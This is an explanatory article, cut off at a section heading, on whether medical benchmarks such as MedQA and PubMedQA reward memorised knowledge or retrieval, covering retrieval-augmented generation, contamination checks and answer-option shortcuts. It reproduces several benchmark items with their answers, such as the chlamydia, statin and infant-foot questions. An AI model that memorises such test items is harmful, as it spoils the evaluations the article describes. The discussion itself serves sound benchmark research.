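# Why biomedical question-answering benchmarks such as MedQA and PubMedQA can reward memorised knowledge rather than retrieval

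## What MedQA and PubMedQA ask, and what they give the model

MedQA and PubMedQA are public sets of medical questions with known answers. Researchers use them to test language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on medicine. MedQA, released in 2020, contains multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams. PubMedQA, released in 2019, uses the titles of biomedical research articles as questions, and the answer to each is yes, no or maybe. Developers commonly report accuracy on one or both when they announce a model with medical uses.

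A language model may answer a medical question from what it learned in training or, if it has a search tool, by looking the answer up. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the answer, because a source can be checked and updated. An accuracy score alone doesn't show which method the model used.

### Where an answer can come from

A language model learns by predicting words in a very large body of text. Training adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, which end up encoding a fair amount of factual content. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce from those weights without a document in front of it. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) measured it in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* They took T5, a Google model, and trained it further on general-knowledge questions without the documents that came with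 them. On Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, the smallest version they tried (220 million parameters) got 25.9% right and the largest (11 billion) got 32.6%, which was about level with several systems of the time that searched for their answers. They called the task "closed-book question answering", after exams that students take from memory. They noted as drawbacks that T5 gave no indication of where an answer came from and made up realistic-looking answers when it was uncertain.

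In the same year Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, described the main alternative. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a set-up in which a search step fetches documents and the model answers with them in its input. Their system had two parts. A retriever compared the question, x, with every passage in a collection and picked out the closest few. A generator, which was an ordinary language model, then received the question together with a passage, z, and produced an answer, y. In the simpler of their two versions the probability of an answer is

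p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor expresses how well a passage matches the question, and the second how likely the generator is to write that answer after reading it, so a close match counts for more than a loose one. The collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. This system scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the comparison, and the team could update its knowledge by swapping the collection, with no retraining. Many later systems skip the joint probability and simply paste the retrieved passages into the prompt.

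A model with a search step can still answer from knowledge stored in its weights. Lewis and colleagues' system answered Natural Questions items correctly 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer. A correct answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the search helped. Testing that requires running the same model on the same questions without search.

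The material a tester gives the model therefore heavily affects what the test measures. In a closed-book test, the model gets the question, and the options if there are any, but no documents or tools. For example, it might have to pick which of four drugs reverses heparin. In an evidence-supplied test, the model also gets the passage that contains the answer, as when it reads the abstract of a blood-pressure trial and states whether the drug worked. A retrieval-required test uses questions that a model can answer reliably only by finding a source or querying a tool, such as which trials for a rare cancer are recruiting patients this week. "Retrieval-required" describes the question, whereas the other two terms describe what the tester provides. A tester can therefore ask a retrieval-required question closed-book, in which case the model has to guess or decline.

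### MedQA: a search task that became a closed-book exam

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from medical board exams. It has 12,723 English questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), 34,251 simplified Chinese questions from mainland China, and 14,123 traditional Chinese questions from Taiwan. The team collected real and mock exam questions that were free to read online, scraping the English ones from three exam-preparation sites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. It removed duplicates, shuffled the options, and deleted one wrong option at random from each English question, leaving four choices, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The "MedQA" scores that developers quote for their models usually refer to the 1,273 English test questions.

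Nearly all of MedQA's English questions are patient cases. The MedQA team sampled 100 of them and found that 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, treatment, test or mechanism, while the other two asked for a single fact.

One question that Jin and colleagues print is about a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex with someone he met on a trip to Cancun. He has type I diabetes, his mother has rheumatoid arthritis, and he has no sores or rash on examination. His urine contains white blood cells and is positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme those cells release, but the culture is negative. The question is what most likely explains his symptoms, and the choices are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that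 causes syphilis.

The answer is chlamydia. White cells in the urine point to inflammation in the urinary tract. The negative culture argues against the usual bacteria but doesn't rule out chlamydia, which does not grow in a routine urine culture, and the trip accounts for the exposure. The mother's arthritis is presumably included to make lupus a plausible wrong answer. The team printed the evidence that a search should retrieve beside the item. It comes from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, which says that at least a third of men with a chlamydial infection of the urethra have no evident signs of urethritis, but that they generally do have white cells in the urine and a positive esterase test. A model that learned this fact in training can answer without retrieving that passage.

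MedQA was released in 2020 as an "open-domain" task, which at the time meant that the system had to find its own evidence in a large collection of text before answering. The release included that collection, which for the English questions was 18 textbooks commonly used by medical students, split into 231,581 paragraphs. Two medical experts reviewed 100 questions and judged that the books held enough evidence to answer 88 of them.

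The baseline systems worked in two stages. A document retriever ranked paragraphs with BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. A document reader, usually a small pretrained language model, then used the top paragraphs and the question to score each option. The best English result was 36.7%, from BioBERT-Large, a reader with extra training on biomedical articles. A cruder method with no reader did almost as well, at 36.1%. It added each option in turn to the question, ran the search, and chose the option with the highest search score.

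These low scores were mostly due to poor retrieval. Two doctors read the top 25 paragraphs that the retriever returned for each of 100 questions. They found complete evidence for 24 questions, partial evidence for 8, and none for 68, although the books as a whole covered the large majority of such cases. In one failure, a long case describes a woman with poorly controlled diabetes and then, in its last few lines, her newborn son, who is jittery and has what looks like a seizure. The question is about the baby, but most of the words in the case are about the mother, so word matching returned mostly paragraphs on managing diabetes in pregnancy. To find the answer, a system has to establish the mother's condition first and then search for its effect on the child. Questions that need two or more linked facts, each used to find the next, are called multi-hop questions. Jin and colleagues concluded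 that the bottleneck was the retriever's inability to make the second hop.

MedQA began as a test that relied heavily on retrieval, and retrieval was the part that failed. Candidates for a medical licence sit the exam without their books, but Jin and colleagues gave their models access to textbooks because people learn from them over years of training. They considered training the models further on the textbooks, but decided against it because 12 to 15 million tokens (words and pieces of words) is tiny beside the billions that pretraining normally uses. The retriever was, in effect, there to supply medical knowledge that the models of 2020 had not learned in training.

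Larger models acquired that medical knowledge in pretraining. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model with no special medical training, on MedQA. With only the question and the options in its prompt, it scored 46.0%. The best older system, a BERT model fine-tuned for the task and equipped with retrieval, scored 44.6%. Adding Wikipedia passages from a BM25 search to the prompt raised InstructGPT's score to 47.3%. A gain that small is easy to forgo when skipping retrieval also avoids building and maintaining a search index, and many groups skipped it. In a 2023 revision of the paper, Liévin and colleagues wrote that asking a model to write out its reasoning and combining many of its answers by vote had become commonplace, while retrieval "remains less common".

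Google's work on medical models established the habit of testing models on MedQA without the textbooks. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, combined MedQA, PubMedQA and several other sets into one benchmark, MultiMedQA. Their summary lists MedQA's format as a question plus answer choices. They still call MedQA "open domain", but they now use the phrase to mean that a model's answer isn't limited to a specified source, and the model need not consult any source at all. Their model Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous best, using its parametric knowledge and careful prompting. The test suited their purpose because they wanted to know how much clinical knowledge a model encodes, and giving it textbooks would have made that harder to measure. The score is misleading if a reader takes it as a measure of how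 well a model finds and uses medical evidence. Scores have since risen so high that Vals AI's *MedQA* page, last updated in April 2026 with a top score of 96.5%, lists the benchmark as archived.

### PubMedQA: the evidence comes with the question

PubMedQA has never included a search step. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) designed it to test whether a model can reason over research findings, especially numerical ones. (This is Qiao Jin, not the Di Jin of the MedQA paper.) They found that about 760,000 articles in PubMed, the search engine for biomedical literature, have a question as their title. Around 120,000 of those also have a structured abstract, with labelled parts such as methods, results and conclusions. Each of these articles already contains a question, data and an answer, so turning one into a test item takes very little writing.

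Each PubMedQA question comes from the title of an article. The abstract without its conclusion is the "context", and the conclusion is the "long answer". For 1,000 articles, two medical students also labelled the answer by hand as yes, no or maybe. Only the first annotator saw the conclusion. When their labels differed, they discussed the article and dropped it if they could not agree. They also discarded about half of the 2,173 titles they looked at because those titles could not be answered with yes, no or maybe.

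Two further subsets came out of the same process, mainly as training material.

| Subset | Questions | Where the questions come from | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1,000 | Articles with a question as their title | Two human annotators |
| Unlabelled | 61,200 | Articles with a question as their title | No labels |
| Generated | 211,300 | Titles that are statements, which a program turned into questions | A rule: "no" if the title's verb is negated, otherwise "yes" |

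The rule for the generated subset is rough and makes 92.8% of the answers "yes". This does not directly affect the scores, because the standard test uses only 500 of the hand-labelled questions and leaves the other 500 for training and tuning.

Jin and colleagues defined two test settings. In the "reasoning-free" setting, the model reads the question and the abstract's conclusion, which usually states the answer plainly. In the "reasoning-required" setting, which is the standard one, the model reads the question and the rest of the abstract and has to infer the conclusion. The name "reasoning-required" is easy to misread, because the model has to reason from text it is given but does not have to find any. Both settings are evidence-supplied in the terms used here.

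In a sample of 200 PubMedQA questions, 96.5% required some reasoning about quantities, most often a comparison between two groups of patients. But in 75.5% of the sample, the abstract also described the numbers in words, for instance by calling a difference significant, and only 21% gave the model the numbers alone.

Answering "yes" to every PubMedQA question scores 55.2%, the share of "yes" labels. The best of the 2019 baseline models, a BioBERT trained in stages on all three subsets, reached 68.1%. The second annotator, a medical student who read the abstracts without their conclusions, scored 78.0%, while the first annotator, who could read the conclusions, scored 90.4%. Jin and colleagues marked both against the labels the pair finally agreed on, and describe the results as lower bounds on what people can do. Later reports that a model has passed "human performance" on PubMedQA generally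 mean this one annotator's 78.0%.

The paper's example item comes from Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou (2011), whose title is the question: *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?* Statins are cholesterol-lowering drugs, and atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often follows heart surgery. The context describes 221 patients who had bypass surgery at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. The researchers excluded 18 of them and reviewed the records of the other 203, of whom 77 had taken statins before the operation and 126 had not. Atrial fibrillation followed in 16% of the patients who had taken statins and 33% of those who had not, a difference that the researchers call significant in the abstract (p = 0.005). An analysis that took other factors into account also linked statins to a lower risk, though the confidence interval for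 the odds ratio (0.107 to 0.998) only just excluded 1, which would mean no effect.

The context ends here, without the study's conclusion that statin therapy before surgery "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation. The label is "yes". To answer correctly, a model has to identify the two groups the question is about, recognise that 16% is less than 33%, and connect a lower rate with the word "reduce" in the question. It needs very little knowledge of statins, and it doesn't have to choose between studies, judge the quality of this one, or find out whether anyone has repeated it.

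That last point follows from the annotators' rule, which gives a question a "yes" if the results in that paper indicate it. Jin and colleagues state that the answer is "not universal but context-dependent". They chose this rule because almost any medical question deserves a "maybe" if one considers every circumstance, and a test on which "maybe" is always right would be useless. The rule causes no difficulty when the abstract is attached, but the statins item is much less settled as a general question about medicine. A small retrospective study at one hospital cannot rule out that the two groups differed in other ways. *Perioperative statin administration with decreased risk of postoperative atrial fibrillation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2017) pooled 18 randomised trials and found a lower risk with statins, but only in bypass patients. A placebo-controlled trial of 1,922 people having heart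 surgery found practically the same rate in both groups (21.1% with the drug and 20.5% without). A system that retrieved and read all of this might reasonably answer "maybe", and PubMedQA would mark it wrong.

The standard set-up has not changed since. The official PubMedQA leaderboard ranks models in the reasoning-required setting, so every model on it was given the abstract. The code that evaluators run today also supplies it. In Inspect Evals' *PubMedQA*, part of a public collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, the prompt contains an instruction to answer "given the context", followed by the abstract, the question and the three choices. The familiar scores do not come from the variant without the abstract, which researchers call PubMedQA*.

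Developers now usually run MedQA closed-book, giving the model no documents to consult, and PubMedQA with the evidence supplied, so the model doesn't need to search for it. Singhal and colleagues class MedQA as open domain and PubMedQA as closed domain, which could easily mislead a newcomer into thinking that MedQA is open-book. Flan-PaLM set the record on both benchmarks in December 2022, scoring 67.6% on MedQA and 79.0% on PubMedQA, without having to search for a document in either test.

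## Answering from memory: known facts and questions seen in training

People who object that a language model has "memorised" MedQA may mean that it knows the medicine or that it saw the questions during training. In the chlamydia question, for instance, the model may have learned how the infection shows up in urine tests, or it may have seen the question itself, with the trip to Cancun, the four options and the answer. Knowing the medicine is a real skill that takes medical students years to acquire and carries over to other patients. Having seen a question helps only with that question, and it makes the score a poor guide to how the model would do on new ones. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data.

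A model can answer without searching if it remembers either the relevant facts or the question itself. Proof that MedQA's questions were not in the training data would therefore make its scores better evidence of medical knowledge, but not better evidence of retrieval. Both kinds of memory matter less on PubMedQA, because the standard test supplies the abstract without its conclusion. They may still help a little, since the conclusion is public in PubMed and a model may have read it in training.

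### MedQA scores since 2020

Most of the progress on MedQA since 2020 has come from models without documents or tools. After Flan-PaLM set a record, Liévin and colleagues scored 62.5% with Llama 2 70B, which anyone could download, passing the exam's threshold of roughly 60%. Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in 2023.

The best scores in more recent tests are close to 100%. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, gave ten models the full set of 1,273 questions with no worked examples and no search. Scores ranged from 63.1% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 93.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMedEval*, tested 172 models with downloadable weights, using prompts with five worked examples but no retrieved text. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 97.5% on US licensing questions taken from MedQA. The two English sets in *OpenMedEval*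 contain only 453 questions in total, so that score covers at most about a third of the usual test, but it is close to the top score of 96.5% on Vals AI's list.

| Published | Model | MedQA score | Documents or tools | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT-Large | 36.7% | Search over 18 textbooks | Jin and colleagues |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | 46.0% | None | Liévin and colleagues |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | 47.3% | Wikipedia passages | Liévin and colleagues |
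| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | None | Singhal and colleagues |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | None | Bi and colleagues, citing Google |
| 2026 | GPT-4o | 88.2% | None | Shao and colleagues |
| 2026 | o3-mini | 93.0% | None | Shao and colleagues |
| 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | 97.5% (smaller set) | None | Bi and colleagues |

PubMedQA scores have hardly moved since Flan-PaLM's 79.0%. The ten models that Shao and colleagues tested differed by 30 points on MedQA, but all scored between 73.7% and 79.3% on PubMedQA when given the abstracts. This is roughly what one would expect if the two tests measure different things. A model that has learned more medicine does much better on MedQA, but only slightly better on PubMedQA, which includes the relevant findings. The way two students labelled ambiguous abstracts as yes, no or maybe probably also limits any model's score.

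### How much of the test is recall

Answering a MedQA question correctly may take one remembered fact or several facts in sequence. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025, published in 2026 as *Reasoning or Knowledge*), Thapa, Wu and colleagues tried to measure how many benchmark questions are of each kind. They started with MedXpertQA, a specialist-level exam set of about 2,450 questions that experts had labelled as needing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. They held back 200 of these questions and used the rest to train PubMedBERT, a small language model built on biomedical text, to predict the experts' labels. They then used it to label 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks, including MedQA and PubMedQA.

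The classifier matched the expert label on 81% of the 100 questions in its final test. A medical expert who independently labelled the same questions matched on 79%, so much of the remaining error may come from how blurry the distinction is. On another 100 questions, drawn from the other benchmarks, the classifier agreed with an expert 85% of the time. It may have relied partly on question length, since a rule based only on the number of words in a question got 72%.

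By this measure, only 32.8% of the questions needed multi-step reasoning, and Thapa and colleagues conclude that current evaluations largely measure factual recall. The share was higher for MedQA's US questions, of which the classifier marked 65.4% as reasoning and 34.6% as recall. The overall average is lower partly because a third of the pool comes from MedMCQA, a set of short questions from Indian entrance exams, of which the classifier marked 8.5% as reasoning.

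Other estimates of MedQA's share of recall questions are much lower. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, describes about 2% of the US questions as simple factual recall, which matches the MedQA team's count from its own sample. The higher and lower figures probably measure different things, because a question can describe a patient at length and still depend on a single fact. For example, the classifier labelled one question as reasoning, but an expert judged that it tested knowledge. The question describes a 47-year-old woman with thirst, obesity, high blood pressure, a smoking habit and a page of blood results, and then asks which test screens for kidney damage. Anyone who recognises that she has diabetes needs only to remember that the answer is the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio.

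For PubMedQA, the classifier marked 95.8% of questions as knowledge and 4.2% as reasoning. It learned these categories from exam questions, and neither suits a test that comes with an abstract, so the result doesn't show that models answer PubMedQA from memory. PubMedQA's creators, who looked at the questions and abstracts together, found that nearly all the questions required some reasoning about quantities.

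Thapa and colleagues also found that all the models they compared did better on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, scored 56.9% on knowledge questions and 44.8% on reasoning questions. GPT-4o scored 73.0% and 58.5%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.0% and 68.9%.

Much of this gap comes from the mix of benchmarks. MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the knowledge questions, and it is far harder than most of the other benchmarks. GPT-4o gets only about a quarter of it right. Removing MedXpertQA from the published figures reverses the gap. GPT-4o then gets about 78% of the knowledge questions and 81% of the reasoning questions right, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 show the same pattern. Within MedQA, where difficulty is more even, the stronger models do slightly better on recall. GPT-4o scored 91.1% on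 MedQA's knowledge questions and 86.9% on its reasoning questions, and o4-mini scored 94.8% and 92.1%. The best models of 2025 were good at both parts of MedQA, so the claim that their scores reflect recall alone is too strong.

Reasoning can also improve a model's recall. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, correctly answered about 52% of each kind of MedQA question when it had to pick an option immediately. When Thapa and colleagues asked it to work step by step first, it reached 60.7% on the reasoning questions and 70.7% on the knowledge questions. The prompt added no medical information, so the model evidently had many of the facts in its weights but could not use them without writing something out first.

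Knowledge of this kind can also be fragile. In another experiment, the team started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I think the answer is {wrong answer}, but I am not sure", and let the model continue. The accuracy of MedReason-8B, a Llama model trained on medical reasoning examples, fell from 54.9% to 28.1% on knowledge questions and from 41.2% to 16.8% on reasoning questions. GPT-4o lost about five points on knowledge questions, and o4-mini lost almost nothing. The smaller model had no source to check the suggestion against, and its memorised knowledge was often too weak to override it.

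The reasoning questions still do not test retrieval. One describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor and is sweating and wheezing, with constricted pupils. The model has to recognise poisoning by an organophosphate, a type of pesticide, and then recall that the treatment is atropine and pralidoxime. This is a multi-hop question, but a closed-book model can complete both steps from its parametric knowledge, as a well-prepared student would from memory.

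### Looking for test questions in the training data

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. Researchers usually do this with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. They first remove differences in capitals and punctuation, then split every test question into all its overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and store these in an index. They split the training documents in the same way and flag any that contain a run from the index. A run of 13 words rarely recurs by accident, and the method can catch a question that someone has shortened or embedded in a longer text.

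Agha and Anwar (2026), in *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, checked candidate training data for a medical model against 16,303 questions from ten public medical test sets. They removed 4,015 of the 30,058 candidate items (13.4%) because each either matched a test question exactly or shared a 13-word run with one. Only 188 were exact matches, so a search for exact duplicates would have missed over 95% of the removed items. Of the items removed, 2,642 came from a set of worked solutions to USMLE questions and 1,369 from the MedReason training set.

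Anyone who assembles medical training data from public sources is therefore likely to include test material by accident. Thapa and colleagues found benchmark questions in the training data of two published medical models. The data for one of them, m1, included questions from PubMedQA. They retrained both models on filtered data before comparing them.

Agha and Anwar could clean only the data that they added. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which was released after the benchmarks, and they acknowledge that its training data may already have included the questions. Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers can't search it directly and sometimes search an open collection instead. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, cite one such search by Gallifant and colleagues, who looked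 for eight-word overlaps between MedQA's test questions and Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found them for 99.21% of the questions.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on matches of only eight words. "Which of the following is the most likely" is eight words long and appears in many exam questions, so a match on that phrase alone would show only that Dolma contains some exam questions. Even a 13-word match can come from stock wording, because "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in this patient's management" has 14 words. Some of the 4,015 items that Agha and Anwar removed may have matched only on such wording, although when cleaning training data, discarding too much does less harm than discarding too little.

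When the training data is secret, researchers have to test the model itself. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) introduced a method called MELD, short for "memorization effects Levenshtein detector". It works as follows:

1. Split the text of a test question in half.
2. Give the model the first half and ask it to continue, up to the length of the second half.
3. Count the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the model's continuation, g, into the real second half, s. This count is the Levenshtein distance, d(g, s).
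4. Convert the distance to a similarity score by dividing it by the largest value it could take, which is the length of the longer text, and subtracting the result from 1:

similarity = 1 − d(g, s) / max(|g|, |s|)

If the second half is 400 characters long and the model's version needs 12 changes to match it, the similarity is 1 − 12/400, or 0.97. The method counts anything from 0.95 upwards as a near-exact match and reports the percentage of a benchmark's questions with such a match. In the chlamydia question, the first half might stop just after the trip. A model that has never seen the question could guess that a urine test comes next, but it would be very unlikely to produce the same sequence of findings in the same words.

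In a 2023 follow-up, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, the same team used MELD to test whether GPT-4 had memorised the medical benchmarks and found no evidence that it had. They add that such a test can't guarantee that the model never saw the data.

Shao and colleagues later ran MELD on a wider range of models, using eight medical question sets that included MedQA and PubMedQA. OpenAI's models had median similarities of 20% to 25%, some of which comes from the letters and common words that any two English passages share. The open models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B scored much higher. Some of them reproduced question text from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two general academic tests with medical sections, with over 95% of the characters correct. This is good evidence that those models saw MMLU questions, but only weak evidence that they saw MedQA questions.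 The team also read the high-scoring cases from two of the other sets by hand and attributed part of the similarity to standard medical phrasing.

A third method measures how much a model's answers vary. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, used it on MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 hard questions that they selected from ten public datasets, again including MedQA and PubMedQA. For each question, they had the model write one answer by always choosing the likeliest next word, and 50 more with some randomness. The wording should vary if the model is reasoning afresh, but stay nearly the same if it is reciting. They flagged a question if more than 1% of the 50 random answers, meaning at least one, were within a 5% edit distance of the first answer.

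The share of questions flagged ranged from 0.4% for GPT-4o to 25.2% for Google's medical model MedGemma-27B. It was 11.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 5.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues then retested the models on 200 questions that had not been flagged. Accuracy dropped noticeably for MedGemma-27B and Llama 3.3 70B, while expert-style marks for the quality of the models' reasoning barely changed. These results are consistent with the two models having memorised some answers. However, models also tend to answer easy questions more consistently, so removing the flagged questions may have made the test harder.

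These methods are much better at confirming contamination than at ruling it out. Shao and colleagues describe MELD as having "high precision but unknown recall", meaning that its hits are usually right but nobody knows how many cases it misses. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test flags 10% of the questions a model has seen and 0.1% of those it hasn't. If we start with a 50% chance that the model saw a given question, a flag multiplies the odds by 100 (10% divided by 0.1%) and raises the probability to 99%. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by about 0.9 (90% divided by 99.9%) and lowers the probability only to 47%.

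The methods probably miss many questions that a model has seen. Seeing a question once or twice can make a model more likely to choose the right option without enabling it to recite the text. The model may also have seen a paraphrase, a translation, or a tutor's explanation of the answer. Later training may have changed its style of writing without erasing what it learned. None of the MedThink-Bench questions were flagged for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, although its developers trained it on 20,000 examples drawn from MedQA and MedMCQA, both of which are sources for MedThink-Bench. Those examples may have been different questions from the same sets, but the lack of flags is only weak evidence of that.

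### Scores on newer and unpublished exams

If contamination explained most of the high scores, models should do worse on exams they are less likely to have seen. Two large studies from 2026 found no such drop.

Bi and colleagues compared models' accuracy on the first and last four years of the Chinese national licensing exams from 2017 to 2024, using 4,296 questions in total. Average accuracy was 39.6% on the early exams and 46.9% on the later ones, and 157 of the 168 models with complete results did better on the later exams. A model that relied on having seen the questions should do better on the early exams, because older questions have had longer to spread online.

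The authors are rightly cautious about what this shows. The later exams may have been easier, and the study can't separate that from an effect of memorisation. Many of the models are also recent enough to have trained on material from 2021 to 2023, so both halves could be contaminated. The comparison also concerns Chinese exams, whereas MedQA's US questions have been on public websites since before 2020.

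The German study is stronger. Cirkel and colleagues worked with the institute that sets Germany's state medical exams and got restricted access to 7,485 questions from 2019 to 2024. They tested each model once per question, without retrieval, tools or worked examples. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.3% on the first exam, which students take after two years, and 98.4% on the second, which they take after five. It did slightly better on the questions without images, on which students averaged 71% in the first exam and 75% in the second.

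The team also used training cutoffs, the dates after which nothing entered a model's training data. Three open models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, had cutoffs between the spring and autumn exams of 2024, so their training data could have included the spring questions but not the autumn ones. Their scores fell by 0.1 to 3.4 points from spring to autumn, and none of the drops was statistically significant. The larger drops were all on the second exam, where the scores of models with cutoffs well after both dates fell by the same amount. The most likely explanation is that the autumn paper was a little harder.

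This check could have missed a modest benefit from contamination, because its margins of error were roughly four to seven points either way. It also covers only the three models with suitable cutoffs, none of which scored 98% or 99%. The questions are not entirely secret, either. Cirkel and colleagues mention that earlier researchers obtained German exam questions through commercial study platforms, and accept that models may have learned from paraphrases of that material.

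Even so, the leading models probably score so well because they know the medicine. Leaked questions are unlikely to account for most of a 99% score on an exam with restricted access, in German, across 12 separate sittings. The models' advantage over students seems to be greatest where an exam tests obscure facts. On the second exam's 197 text-only questions that at most 30% of students answered correctly, students averaged 19% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98%. The researchers asked five language models to describe a sample of questions that were hard for students but not for models, and the descriptions centred on recognising specific clinical patterns and recalling narrowly defined diseases, tests and treatments. Questions that were harder for the models than for students tended to require choosing the proper next step under professional rules, sometimes legal or administrative ones. These descriptions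 are only suggestive, because they came from models and outsiders can't read the protected questions.

The German results weaken the claim that high exam scores are due to leaked questions. They also show that a model can answer almost every question on a national medical exam correctly without looking anything up, so such an exam would not test retrieval even if its questions were completely secret.

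### The defence that doctors sit closed-book exams too

Doctors qualify by sitting exams without their books, and few people regard this as a flaw. A doctor in an emergency can't stop to read, and even with time to spare must know enough to suspect the right disease before looking it up. The same applies to a model with a search tool. If it doesn't link the mechanic's symptoms to possible organophosphate poisoning, it may well search for asthma. Testing a model without tools also means that a bad search engine can't cause a poor result. Cirkel and colleagues chose their set-up partly to isolate what the model itself can do.

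This is a good answer to the complaint that MedQA tests only memory. Memorised medical knowledge is worth testing, and a model with very little of it would probably also search poorly.

It is a weaker argument for treating a model's pass as equivalent to a doctor's. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* points out that such questions are designed to test human competencies and don't capture the range and complexity of medical work. An exam can sample a small part of what a doctor does because candidates for a licence have a great deal in common. They have examined patients under supervision, and anyone who can recall the treatment for chlamydia has almost certainly also learned to read a guideline and to ask a colleague when unsure. Exam boards can take those abilities for granted or assess them elsewhere, but a score of 95% doesn't show that a model has them.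 Human candidates are also unlikely to have seen the exam questions beforehand, while we can't be confident that a model hasn't seen MedQA's questions in training.

The defence doesn't address retrieval. Doctors who have passed the exam still look up doses, interactions and new guidelines throughout their careers, and the exam was never meant to measure how well they do it. A model's closed-book score likewise doesn't show whether the model would search when its knowledge is missing or out of date, find the right document, and change its answer. The comparison with doctors' exams doesn't help PubMedQA either, because that benchmark isn't closed-book in its standard form. A closer human equivalent would be a reading-comprehension test in which the examiner gives every candidate the right page.

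## What the answer options give away

Every MedQA question lists the correct answer alongside three wrong ones. A model therefore only has to recognise the answer, which is usually easier than producing it. The list may also contain an option shortcut, a cue that lets a model pick the right option without working out the answer. Unlike contamination, such a cue can raise the score even on questions that have never been published.

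A model can raise its score by ruling out wrong options when it doesn't know the answer. Ruling out an absurd treatment takes much less knowledge than naming the right one. Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions unaided. If it guesses at random among four options on the rest, it will score 85%. If it can first rule out two wrong options each time, it will score 90%.

A model can also choose an option because words in the question are associated with it. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, give the example of a model that picks pneumonia because a productive cough and fever often appear with it in training text, not because of anything in the X-ray. Doctors also use such associations, which are often correct. They become a problem when the link is stronger in exam questions than in patients.

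A model may also favour a certain letter or remember where the right answer was. Position alone helps little on MedQA. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *ReMedQA* that the correct answer was A in 27.7% of the 1,273 test questions and D in 20.8%, so always choosing A would beat random guessing by less than three percentage points.

### One question in four forms

One MedQA question describes a three-week-old boy whose left forefoot turns inward. His heel is in a neutral position, and the foot straightens when the doctor tickles its outer edge. The question asks what to do next. The options are (A) a foot abduction brace, (B) arthrodesis of the forefoot, which is surgery to fuse joints, (C) reassurance, and (D) tarsometatarsal capsulotomy, which is surgery to loosen joints. The answer is reassurance, because the boy has flexible metatarsus adductus, a condition that usually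 corrects itself.

A model that knows very little about foot conditions can probably rule out both surgical options, since few surgeons would operate on a newborn whose foot straightens when tickled. That leaves the brace and reassurance. The rest of the examination is normal, and in exam questions the correct answer is then often "reassurance".

Shuffling the options might move "Reassurance" from C to A. The medical question stays the same, so a model that then gives a different answer was either relying on the position or unsure in the first place.

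When "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option, "Reassurance", the model can no longer pick the option that sounds right. It has to reject the brace, which requires knowing that doctors use it for clubfoot and that this case isn't clubfoot.

Without answer options, the model has to produce "reassurance" itself. Someone then has to decide whether "observe and review in three months" or "teach the parents to stretch the foot" counts as the same answer.

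Cocchieri and colleagues also tried the reverse, hiding the question and showing only the options. On the foot question, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, still chose reassurance. Its written reasoning was that the topic was probably metatarsus adductus or clubfoot, and that the brace is for clubfoot. Across MedQA, it got 44.1% right from the options alone, against 25% for guessing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 38.8% and GPT-OSS-120B got 39.0%. Some of these answers may have been recalled from training, because the researchers told the models in the prompt that they had trained on the dataset and should try to recall the answer. The scores therefore can't separate the use of clues in the options from contamination, but GPT-5-mini's reasoning on the foot question looks like a real inference from the options.

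### What happens when researchers change the options

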